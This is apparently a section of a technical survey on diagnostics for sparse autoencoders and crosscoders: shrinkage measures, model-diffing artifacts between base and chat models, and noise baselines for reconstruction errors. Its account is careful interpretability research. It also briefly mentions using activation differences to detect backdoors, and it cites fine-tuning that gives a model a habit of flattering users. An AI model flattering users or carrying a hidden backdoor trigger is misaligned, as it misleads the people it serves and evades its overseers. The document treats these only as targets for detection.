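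Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and standard SAEs on neuron activations from GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, with a range of L1 coefficients λ. They gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to equalise training compute. γ was about 1 for the Gated SAEs and below 1 for the standard SAEs, where it fell as λ rose and fewer latents were active. They report the same pattern for the larger model Pythia-2.8B, although the layer numbers on that plot match those they use elsewhere for another model, Gemma-7B.

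The falling γ is better evidence of shrinkage than a falling norm ratio would be, because the other ways a higher λ worsens reconstruction don't lower γ.

Only reconstruction error determines the overall scale of a Gated SAE's output, so γ should be 1 on the training distribution once training has converged. The measured γ confirms that the design works as intended and that the scale carries over to held-out text, but it is not independent evidence that the latents are good.

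### The rescale-and-shift test

Gated SAEs also reconstruct better than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents, but correcting shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this by freezing standard SAEs and learning a multiplier and an offset for each latent's strength. The offset can restore the constant amount that an L1 penalty subtracts, which a multiplier alone can't do at every strength.

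The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE, but it takes its encoder directions, decoder directions and choice of active latents from the standard SAE. Any improvement must therefore come from better activation strengths. All the SAEs in this comparison had dictionaries of the same size.

The outcome measure was loss recovered, which is based on the language model's prediction error when reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 0% means the error is as high as when the activations are replaced with zeros, and 100% means it is as low as when they are left unchanged.

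A small gain is unsurprising, because correcting the overall scale reduces the squared error by $\rho^2(1-\gamma)^2$, as a share of the activations' squared norm. When γ is 0.9, this is at most 1%. Adjusting each latent separately can reduce the error more, and loss recovered is a different measure from squared error. Even so, a visible bias in scale can be a minor part of what is wrong with an SAE.

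The rest of the gap could come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both, and an experiment suggests that the encoder matters more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the dictionaries by themselves, replacing the encoders with a search algorithm that chose latents and strengths for each activation. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best standard dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one. The Gated SAE's encoder also came closer to the search algorithm's performance than the standard SAE's encoder did, even with rescaling and shifting added to the standard SAE.

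Part of the difference may come from counting weakly active latents. Standard SAEs tend to have many of these, and they raise L0 without contributing much to the reconstruction. The paper acknowledges that pruning them might close some of the gap. The rescale-and-shift test would not detect this effect because it doesn't change which latents are active.

### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used γ to test a different remedy. They trained more than 500 SAEs on a model that predicts chess moves and more than 500 on a similar model for Othello. Their method, p-annealing, replaces the L1 penalty with $\lambda\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, the penalty pushes equally hard on every active latent. At $p = 0.2$, it pushes about 40 times harder on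 a latent of strength 0.1 than on one of strength 10, so strong latents shrink relatively little.

SAEs trained with p-annealing and Gated SAEs had similar γ values, both closer to 1 than those of standard SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues describe the chess SAEs as having a narrower range of bias, with a γ of about 0.98, compared with about 0.80 for Othello. They don't tie these figures to a particular training method, but suggest that the models or the data may account for the difference between the games.

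At least two more specific explanations are possible. The first is that their formula doesn't subtract the mean activation. Suppose the mean accounts for 90% of the squared norm and the SAE reproduces the mean exactly, while every latent has the right direction but only 80% of the right strength. Then γ is $0.964/0.98$, or about 0.98, but it falls to 0.80 after subtracting the mean from both vectors. So a larger mean in the chess activations could produce this contrast even if the latents shrank equally in both models.

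The second is the loss function. The loss Karvonen and colleagues give for their standard SAEs uses the unsquared length of the error. If the active directions are perpendicular, an L1 penalty then subtracts $\lambda\|x-\hat{x}\|$ from each strength, so activations that are harder to reconstruct shrink more.

An unsquared loss can also move the null away from 1. For example, an SAE might be able to output only one value for three single-entry activations, 1, 1 and 4. Squared error is lowest when that value is the mean, 2, but unsquared error is lowest at the median, 1. An SAE trained to minimize unsquared error would therefore output 1 and have a γ of 0.5, even without an L1 penalty. This example is extreme, but it shows why one should check the training loss before treating a γ below 1 as evidence of L1 shrinkage.

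### Faults that leave γ at 1

A γ of 1 means the reconstruction has no overall error of scale, but even a useless SAE can achieve this. If every latent is dead and the SAE outputs the mean activation for every token, γ is exactly 1 and the explained variance is zero.

Less extreme SAEs can have the same problem. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs for the same language models. All the SAEs had a γ close to 1, but the medical ones explained about 15–20% more variance. The Gemma Scope SAEs' errors were also easier to predict with a linear function of the activation, a sign that their dictionaries were missing directions. γ can't detect such errors because it tests only whether the error has, on average, a component along the reconstruction.

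Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that shrinkage remedies in general may leave an SAE with accurate strengths but the wrong dictionary, because correlated inputs can make several dictionaries fit equally well.

Errors in different latents can also cancel. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions and should both have strength 1. If one has strength 0.8 and the other 1.14, γ is 1. Because γ weights contributions by squared length, weak latents barely affect it. If an L1 penalty reduces one latent from 10 to 9.5 and another from 1 to 0.5, γ is 0.95 even though the second latent has lost half its strength.

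This matters to researchers who use individual strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* lists uses that shrinkage can distort, including ranking latents by strength and setting thresholds for anomaly detection. Its refitting test suits these cases better because it finds the best strength for every active latent on every input. Rescaling and shifting is a compromise between refitting and γ, since it fits two numbers per latent, while γ is one number for the whole dataset.

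Changing the data can change γ even if the SAE was trained without an L1 penalty. Suppose an encoder estimates a latent's strength from an input to which unrelated concepts add noise. The mean square is 4 for the true strength and 1 for the noise. Ignoring the ReLU, the best estimate is 0.8 times the noisy value, and γ is 1. On new data without the noise, the same SAE still multiplies by 0.8, so γ falls to 0.8. If the noise grows to a mean square of 4, γ rises to 1.6. A γ measured on unfamiliar text therefore reflects both the training penalty and the mismatch between datasets.

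Finally, γ becomes unstable when the reconstructions are close to zero, because it is then the ratio of two tiny numbers. If a reconstruction has a norm ratio of 0.01, γ is 0.5 at a cosine similarity of 0.02 and 2 at a cosine similarity of 0.005. Karvonen and colleagues saw unstable values in SAEs whose L0 was near zero and treated those SAEs as degenerate.

### Using γ alongside other measures

Most of these faults are easier to spot when a paper reports γ alongside other measures. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* reports explained variance and cosine similarity as well as its two shrinkage metrics. If the norm ratio is computed from root-mean-square norms, dividing it by γ gives the pooled cosine, which separates errors in direction from errors in scale.

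γ and the norm ratio are still easy to confuse. O'Neill and colleagues derive γ correctly but then describe it as how much the decoder underestimates the norm of its input, which is what the norm ratio measures. For example, the unshrunk projection underestimates the norm by 20% but has a γ of 1.

Papers that report only a norm ratio often contain enough information to estimate γ. If $r$ is the root-mean-square ratio and $u$ is the unexplained share of the squared norm, then

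$$\gamma = \frac{2r^2}{r^2 + 1 - u} .$$

For the two Pythia-70m SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues compared, using explained variance in place of $1-u$, the formula gives a γ of 1.00 for TopK and 0.95 for the AEN-SAE. These figures are as approximate as the null ratios for the same SAEs, but they show that shrinkage makes the AEN-SAE's reconstructions about 5% too short.

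## Telling apart the causes of a misleading ratio between two models

The norm ratio and γ describe how well a tool reconstructs the activations of a single network. When a diagnostic compares two networks, several mechanisms can produce the same reading, and knowing the null isn't enough to tell which one did. The best-documented case is a ratio that researchers use to find the concepts a language model gains when it becomes a chatbot.

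A chatbot starts as a base model, which only continues text. Chat tuning then trains it to follow instructions and hold conversations. This is one kind of fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Model diffing is the search for what fine-tuning changed inside the model. Because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, researchers hope the list of changes is short enough to understand. Such a list might also expose any faults that fine-tuning introduced, such as a habit of flattering users.

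### Crosscoders and the three peaks

A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that can learn one dictionary for two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design. Both models process the same text, and an encoder turns their two activations for each token into a single list of strengths $f$. Each latent $j$ has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for each model's reconstruction. A latent is therefore active for both models or for neither, but it can contribute more to one than to the other. The loss is

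$$\|x^{\text{base}}-\hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

The decoder vectors don't need a fixed length here, because the penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths of its vectors.

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the latent's base vector has nothing to reconstruct, so its length should fall to zero. The relative decoder norm difference measures this:

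$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

It is 1 when the base vector has zero length, 0 when the chat vector does, and 0.5 when the two are equally long.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths formed three clear groups, which they interpreted as specific to the base model, shared, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand specific latents. They called the work preliminary and reported that most of these latents were not immediately interpretable.

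Several later papers instead use one model's share of the summed lengths, which has a different scale. If the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector, Δnorm is 0.9 but the chat model's share is 0.83, so a cut-off for one measure doesn't suit the other.

### Complete Shrinkage

A concept absent from the base model should produce a base vector of zero length, but a zero-length base vector doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways an L1 crosscoder can make a shared concept look chat-only.

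They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. Take a latent with a fixed strength of 1 that should contribute 1 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, along the same direction. If its decoder vectors have lengths $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$(1-a)^2 + (0.4-b)^2 + \lambda(a+b).$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each length, stopping at zero, as it does with the strengths in an ordinary SAE. With $\lambda = 1$, the lengths become 0.5 and 0, so Δnorm is 1. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's level.

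The table below varies the base contribution and leaves everything else the same.

| Base contribution | Base vector's length | Δnorm with penalty | Δnorm without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any base contribution of 0.5 or less gives a Δnorm of exactly 1. Even a concept 60% as strong in the base model as in the chat model reaches 0.9, where Minder and colleagues begin their chat-only group. The penalty therefore pushes a smooth range of differences towards a peak at 1.

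This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used the length of the two vectors concatenated, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, it would shrink them in proportion. The example would then give lengths of 0.54 and 0.21 and the correct Δnorm of 0.8. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalising the joint length produces no exclusive latents.

But the peaks don't prove there is an artifact. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also built synthetic activations from a known mixture of shared and exclusive concepts, and the crosscoder's relative lengths again had three peaks. Real exclusive concepts and Complete Shrinkage can both put latents at an end of the scale, so the histogram is not enough to distinguish them.

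### Latent Decoupling

The other mechanism, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same concept in the two models. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models, but out of 100 tokens, it appears in both on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 20.

A sensible dictionary would have one shared latent for the 60 tokens and one exclusive latent for each set of 20. But two latents can give the same reconstruction as these three. One has only a chat vector and is active on all 80 tokens where the chat model has the concept. The other has only a base vector and is active on the base model's 80 tokens.

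If every vector has length 1, the L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries. In the sensible dictionary, the shared latent adds 2 on each of its 60 tokens and the exclusive latents add 1 on each of their 40, for a total of 160. The two-latent dictionary's penalty is $80 + 80 = 160$. Nothing in the loss favours the sensible dictionary, even though the two-latent one contains a "chat-only" latent for a concept that the base model also has on three-quarters of the same tokens.

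BatchTopK counts active latents, so it distinguishes the dictionaries. The three-latent version uses 100 activations in total and the two-latent version uses 160. A BatchTopK crosscoder has a fixed number of activations, so avoiding the duplicates frees 60 for other concepts, though it requires one more dictionary entry. BatchTopK also puts no direct penalty on decoder vector length, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage.

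### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues needed a test that doesn't rely on the length of the base vector. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's chat vector and asks how much of it would best fit the base model's activations. If $f_t$ is the latent's strength on token $t$ and $y_t$ is the activation to fit, the best multiplier is

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta'}\sum_t \|\beta' f_t\, d^{\text{chat}} - y_t\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_t)}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_t f_t^2}.$$

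This is the same least-squares calculation that gives $1/\gamma$, applied to one latent instead of a whole reconstruction.

In the Complete Shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 0.5. It has to grow by a factor of 0.8 to match the base contribution of 0.4, and by a factor of 2 to match the chat contribution of 1. The ratio of the two is

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{0.8}{2} = 0.4,$$

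which is the concept's true relative size in the base model. Δnorm had put it at zero.

The value 0.8 would be misleading by itself because β depends on how much the penalty has shrunk the chat vector. If $\lambda$ were 0.4, that vector would have length 0.8 and the two multipliers would be 0.5 and 1.25, but their ratio would still be 0.4.

Minder and colleagues give another reason for using a ratio. In superposition, concept directions overlap, so even a latent that is truly specific to the chat model can fit the base activations a little. The ratio expresses this overlap relative to the chat multiplier but doesn't remove it. Suppose other concepts add 0.3 to both multipliers, and the latent's own concept adds 1 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. Then ν is $0.3/1.3 \approx 0.23$, so the value expected for a truly chat-specific latent is above zero and depends on the overlap.

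A high ν shows that a latent is not chat-specific, but not why. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with two other targets in place of the activations:

- **The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$,** uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other latents, $y = x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{k\neq j} f_k d_k$. It detects Complete Shrinkage, which leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error.
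- **The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$,** uses each model's full reconstruction, $y = \hat{x}$. It detects Latent Decoupling, in which other latents have already reconstructed the concept in the base model.

The subtraction leaves out latent $j$. If it included $j$, a well-reconstructed concept would leave nothing in the chat model's error, and the error ratio's denominator would be close to zero.

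These are the values for the two worked examples and for two ideal latents, assuming the rest of the reconstruction is perfect.

| Case | Δnorm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage example | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling example | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Concept equally present, one shared latent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

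The first three cases have the same Δnorm, and the two ratios separate them.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents, on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They chose training settings that gave both crosscoders an L0 of about 100. They counted a latent as chat-only if its Δnorm was at least 0.9 and as shared if its Δnorm was between 0.4 and 0.6.

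By that count, the L1 crosscoder looked far more productive than the BatchTopK crosscoder, with 3,176 chat-only latents against 134, but the ratios reversed this impression. Minder and colleagues calibrated both ratios on a sample of shared latents, for which both should be high. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only latents overlapped considerably with those of the shared latents, and the error ratios reached about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios did not overlap and the error ratios were close to zero.

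A latent counted as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most chat-only latents passed this test in the BatchTopK crosscoder but failed it in the L1 crosscoder. The BatchTopK latents included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and several kinds of request the model should refuse.

A separate check found direct signs of decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). A similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found no such pairs. But 109 is small compared with 3,176, so if decoupling is common, the base model's version of a concept must usually be spread over several latents.

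The two crosscoders had similar sparsity but different reconstruction quality. The L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in held-out activations, and the BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88%. A larger error can contain more concepts that the base reconstruction misses, so some of the difference in error ratios could reflect poorer reconstruction in general. Complete Shrinkage also adds to the error, so its effect is hard to separate from that of generally poorer reconstruction.

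Minder and colleagues repeated the work on four other pairs of models. The percentages in the table below are the share of apparently exclusive latents that they count as false, meaning those with ν above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents with Δnorm ≥ 0.9 | False | BatchTopK: latents with Δnorm ≥ 0.9 | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
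| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The worst result, 58 false latents out of 59, came from a reasoning model that had received extra reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues list the BatchTopK false rate as 0% for the last two pairs, but those pairs had no latents that could have been false.

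A Δnorm cut-off can also miss real differences between the models. In the medical comparison, 13 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2, yet no latent reached a Δnorm of 0.9. Someone who relied on that cut-off would have concluded that medical training added nothing specific.

On Gemma's chat model, Δnorm agreed with Latent Scaling in the BatchTopK crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. These must be absolute values, because a high Δnorm should go with low ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest ratios were often not the ones with the highest Δnorm. How well Δnorm tracks the ratios can therefore differ between crosscoders trained on the same activations.

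### Testing the latents on the model's predictions

Δnorm and Latent Scaling both describe activations, but Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents these metrics select account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's normal ones. A useful set of latents should give a lower divergence than base activations alone.

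This is a fair test of specificity as well as importance. If a latent is wrongly labeled chat-only, the base activation already contains its concept, so adding the latent duplicates that concept and should help little and may do harm.

They took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δnorm from each crosscoder, ranked them by each method, and compared the top and bottom halves on 512 conversations. They also reported results for tokens 2 to 10, because the base and chat models diverge most at the start of a response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half by Δnorm reduced the divergence on these tokens by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse.

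The L1 crosscoder had learned the useful latents, but ranking by Δnorm did not identify them. Adding the full set of latents cut the early-token divergence by 78% in both crosscoders. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead of Δnorm also produced a top half that nearly matched the BatchTopK one.

Another of their baselines makes the result harder to interpret. Chat models mark the boundaries between the user's messages and their own with special template tokens, and about 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents are active mainly on these. When Minder and colleagues used the real chat activations on template tokens and base activations everywhere else, they did as well as with the better half of the latents, or slightly better. A ranking that merely placed latents active on template tokens higher might therefore also do well on the test.

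The crosscoders also failed to reconstruct part of the chat activation, and over full responses that part carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they captured. So neither count of chat-only latents can be used as a count of what chat tuning added.

### Cut-offs and longer activations

The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 are judgements, and no calculation shows that a real chat-specific latent must fall below them. The looser limit for the reconstruction ratio has some support from the 15 interpretable chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues list from the BatchTopK crosscoder. Their error ratios lie between −0.10 and 0.03, but their reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43. Overlapping concepts would produce this pattern, because the error calculation subtracts the other latents and the reconstruction calculation does not.

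The choice of cut-off affects the size of the difference between methods more than its direction. Minder and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on Gemma's chat model, and BatchTopK had more chat-specific latents at every one. With both ratios below 0.2, BatchTopK had 301 and the other method had 13. But the false rates in the table use a cut-off of 0.6 on ν, which would not flag the Complete Shrinkage example, where ν is 0.4, so those rates may miss milder cases of shrinkage.

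*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) replaces fixed cut-offs on the decoder lengths with a mixture model, which fits several bell curves to the lengths in each training run and places the boundaries between them. The boundaries adapt to the models, but they can't show why a latent belongs to a group. If the mixture model were fitted to an L1 crosscoder, it would treat the peak created by the L1 penalty as a separate group.

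A difference in activation length between the models can also distort the ratio. Chat tuning made Gemma's activations longer, which shifted the whole Δnorm histogram towards the chat-only end. If it had lengthened every activation by 25% and changed nothing else, an unchanged concept would have a Δnorm of 0.6, on the edge of the shared group, and a ν of 0.8. Comparing ν with its values for shared latents largely corrects for this. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average length before training would correct Δnorm too, but it would not help if chat tuning had amplified some concepts more than others.

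### Crosscoders that favour shared latents

Even after the L1 artifacts are fixed, a crosscoder still favors latents shared by both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. When the number of active latents is limited, the crosscoder will favor this one over a latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried giving each model its own limit, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and didn't increase the number of latents that passed their test.

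Competition for space in the dictionary also affects which exclusive latents survive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. In their synthetic data, the difference in frequency appeared only when the dictionary was about as large as the number of true concepts, or smaller. They infer that an exclusive latent has to cover more contexts to get a place in the dictionary. To fix this, they reserve a small set of latents that must be shared and give these a lower sparsity penalty, so that they capture the structure common to both models. The exclusive latents were then active less often and were easier to interpret.

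Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve latents for each model. A latent reserved for one model can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction, so its relative norm is extreme by construction. The norm therefore can't show whether the concept is really exclusive to that model, and they needed an independent test.

Their test trains a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and uses it to translate a latent's direction. They then steer each model by adding the direction to its activations while it generates text, and a language model rates how similar the effects are. If the translated direction has the same effect, the latent is not exclusive. A weak linear map could make any latent look exclusive, so the scores of shared latents are an important control. These scores were nearly the same for the reserved design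 and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder.

When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, most of the reserved latents they tested got the highest exclusivity score. Many of the standard crosscoder's 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms for each model got the lowest score. So the good agreement that Minder and colleagues found under BatchTopK may not extend to models with different architectures. On synthetic data, the reserved design found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones.

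For fine-tuned models, a simpler option is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares this "diff-SAE" with a BatchTopK crosscoder on the Gemma pair. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's advantage grew when each tool used only latents with a low ν, and it persisted when the diff-SAE had only 2,304 latents.

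*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also found that a diff-SAE outperformed a crosscoder, in this case at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The paper suggests that the change makes up much of the difference between two activations but little of the activations themselves.

However, subtraction discards the information needed to tell a new concept from an existing one that has become stronger. A concept that rises from 0.4 to 1 leaves the same difference as a new concept of size 0.6. Latent Scaling can separate these cases because it fits the latent to each model's full activations.

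In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) keep the crosscoder and add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. They tested it on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, including some that had learned false facts, and found latents that controlled the new behaviour in every case. They still rank latents by relative decoder norm, but only to choose three candidates for each model, and then steer the model with each candidate to see whether the behaviour changes. A misleading norm does less damage here because the steering test rules out false candidates before they are reported as findings.

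Other recent papers differ in how much they rely on the norms. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses Δnorm to judge whether a latent belongs to one of two models with different architectures. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows one model through training, combines relative norms with an estimate of how much removing each latent would change the model's answers.

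### New concepts and old ones in new places

Even a latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. When a latent and a concept are each either present or absent, β is the concept's size multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. So ν describes the base model only on tokens where the latent is active. Suppose the base model represents refusal in stories about someone declining a request but not in dangerous questions, where the chat model represents it in the same direction. A latent that is active only on dangerous questions then has a ν of zero, although the base model already had the concept.

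Some of the twin latents in the L1 crosscoder fit this pattern. Of the 109 pairs with matching directions, about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and a few were almost never active together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got a similar result with synthetic data. When both models had a concept but rarely used it on the same input, the crosscoder represented it with exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. This could help explain why they repeatedly found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in real base and fine-tuned models.

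Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that a crosscoder can't distinguish whether chat tuning created a concept or moved an existing one to new contexts. A first step would be to check whether the same direction is ever active in the base model, on any text.

Comparisons between unrelated models need similar caution. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it had their highest exclusivity score. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for those positions with no linear counterpart in Llama, and they point out that Llama may still contain information about the positions.

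## Choosing random perturbations that make a fair comparison

Some diagnostics disturb a network and measure how much its output changes. To judge whether the change is large, researchers compare it with a null reading, the effect of a random disturbance of the same size. A poorly chosen random disturbance can create an apparent defect or hide a real one. A disputed finding about SAE errors shows how much the conclusion can depend on this choice.

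### The finding

If an SAE's reconstruction preserves what matters in an activation, putting it back into the model should barely change the next-token predictions. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on about 2 million tokens with SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and measured the KL divergence

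$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

between the model's normal probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$.

As a baseline, Gurnee added to each original activation a random vector of the same length as the reconstruction error, with every direction equally likely. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as this isotropic noise, depending on the layer.

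Shrinkage could have explained the damage, so Gurnee scaled the original activations down to the length of their reconstructions. This caused almost no KL divergence. Scaling the reconstructions up to the original length slightly increased their KL divergence, which Gurnee attributes to their larger squared error. The damage therefore came from the reconstructions' direction, not their length. Uneven shrinkage could still contribute, because an L1 penalty shrinks weak latents by a larger proportion, which changes the reconstruction's direction as well as its length.

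Another baseline matched the reconstruction's length and its cosine similarity to the original, and therefore also its distance from the original. It did about as little damage as the first baseline, so none of these three quantities explained the gap.

SAE errors at different tokens might also reinforce one another, whereas random errors are independent. To check, Gurnee replaced only token 32 and followed the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The SAE's KL was still more than twice the baseline's at token 32, and also at token 33 except in layer 11.

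Results varied widely around these averages. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions in layer 6 against 500 random vectors each, many reconstructions looked ordinary and many were very bad. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the average ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee also doubted the baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but mostly vary within 500 of them, and the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. Half the squared length of isotropic noise then lies in those other 500 dimensions.

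### Why isotropic noise does less damage

The effect of a small perturbation $\delta$ has a simple approximation. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so it has a minimum at $\delta = 0$. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, the first-order term therefore vanishes, leaving a term that depends on the squared size of the perturbation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives it as

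$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top .$$

The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into a change in the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The Fisher matrix $F$ converts that change into KL divergence. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and one logit rises by 0.2, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00499. If both logits rise by 0.2, the probabilities don't change and the formula gives zero. So two changes of similar size can have very different effects.

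Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared this approximation with measured KL divergence in 99 tests on 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted values had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

The approximation also gives the average effect of random noise. If the activations have $d$ dimensions and covariance $\Sigma$, and the noise has mean squared length $\varepsilon^2$, then

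$$\text{isotropic: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,G}{d}, \qquad\qquad \text{matched to the data: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma},$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose there are 100 dimensions, and only 10 of them carry variance and affect the output. Isotropic noise puts a tenth of its squared length into those 10 dimensions, while matched noise puts all of it there. At equal length, isotropic noise has a tenth of the effect. An SAE whose errors stayed within those 10 dimensions would look ten times worse than the isotropic baseline, even if its errors were otherwise random.

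Uneven variance causes this artifact only if the directions with high variance are also more influential than the others. If all directions were equally influential, both kinds of noise would do equal damage on average. Gurnee's 1,000-dimensional example, in which the high-variance directions are more influential, predicts a ratio of 2, just below the smallest gap measured in the residual stream.

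The formula is less reliable for large perturbations, and replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can be a large perturbation. Activations often sit on plateaus, regions where perturbations change the model's output very little, and the output changes sharply beyond them. The formula explains why isotropic noise is a weak baseline, but it can't predict the exact gap at the distances Gurnee used.

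### Matching the noise to the data

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a more realistic baseline. They drew random activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, then moved an original activation towards them. They rejected isotropic directions as a baseline because these had much less effect. Moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a covariance-matched one, which they took as evidence that the model is especially sensitive to the directions that represent its concepts.

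Their directions had a flaw, however. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from an original activation to a target gives

$$x + \alpha(x_{\text{target}} - x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, x_{\text{target}} .$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, the perturbation removes 30% of the original activation and adds 30% of the target. Its direction contains $-x$, so it is not a fair baseline for directions that don't, such as those of individual SAE latents.

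Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the original activation from the baseline. Their mixture directions are the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which are either real or drawn from the covariance-matched distribution. If activations are sums of concept directions, this difference is also a combination of those directions.

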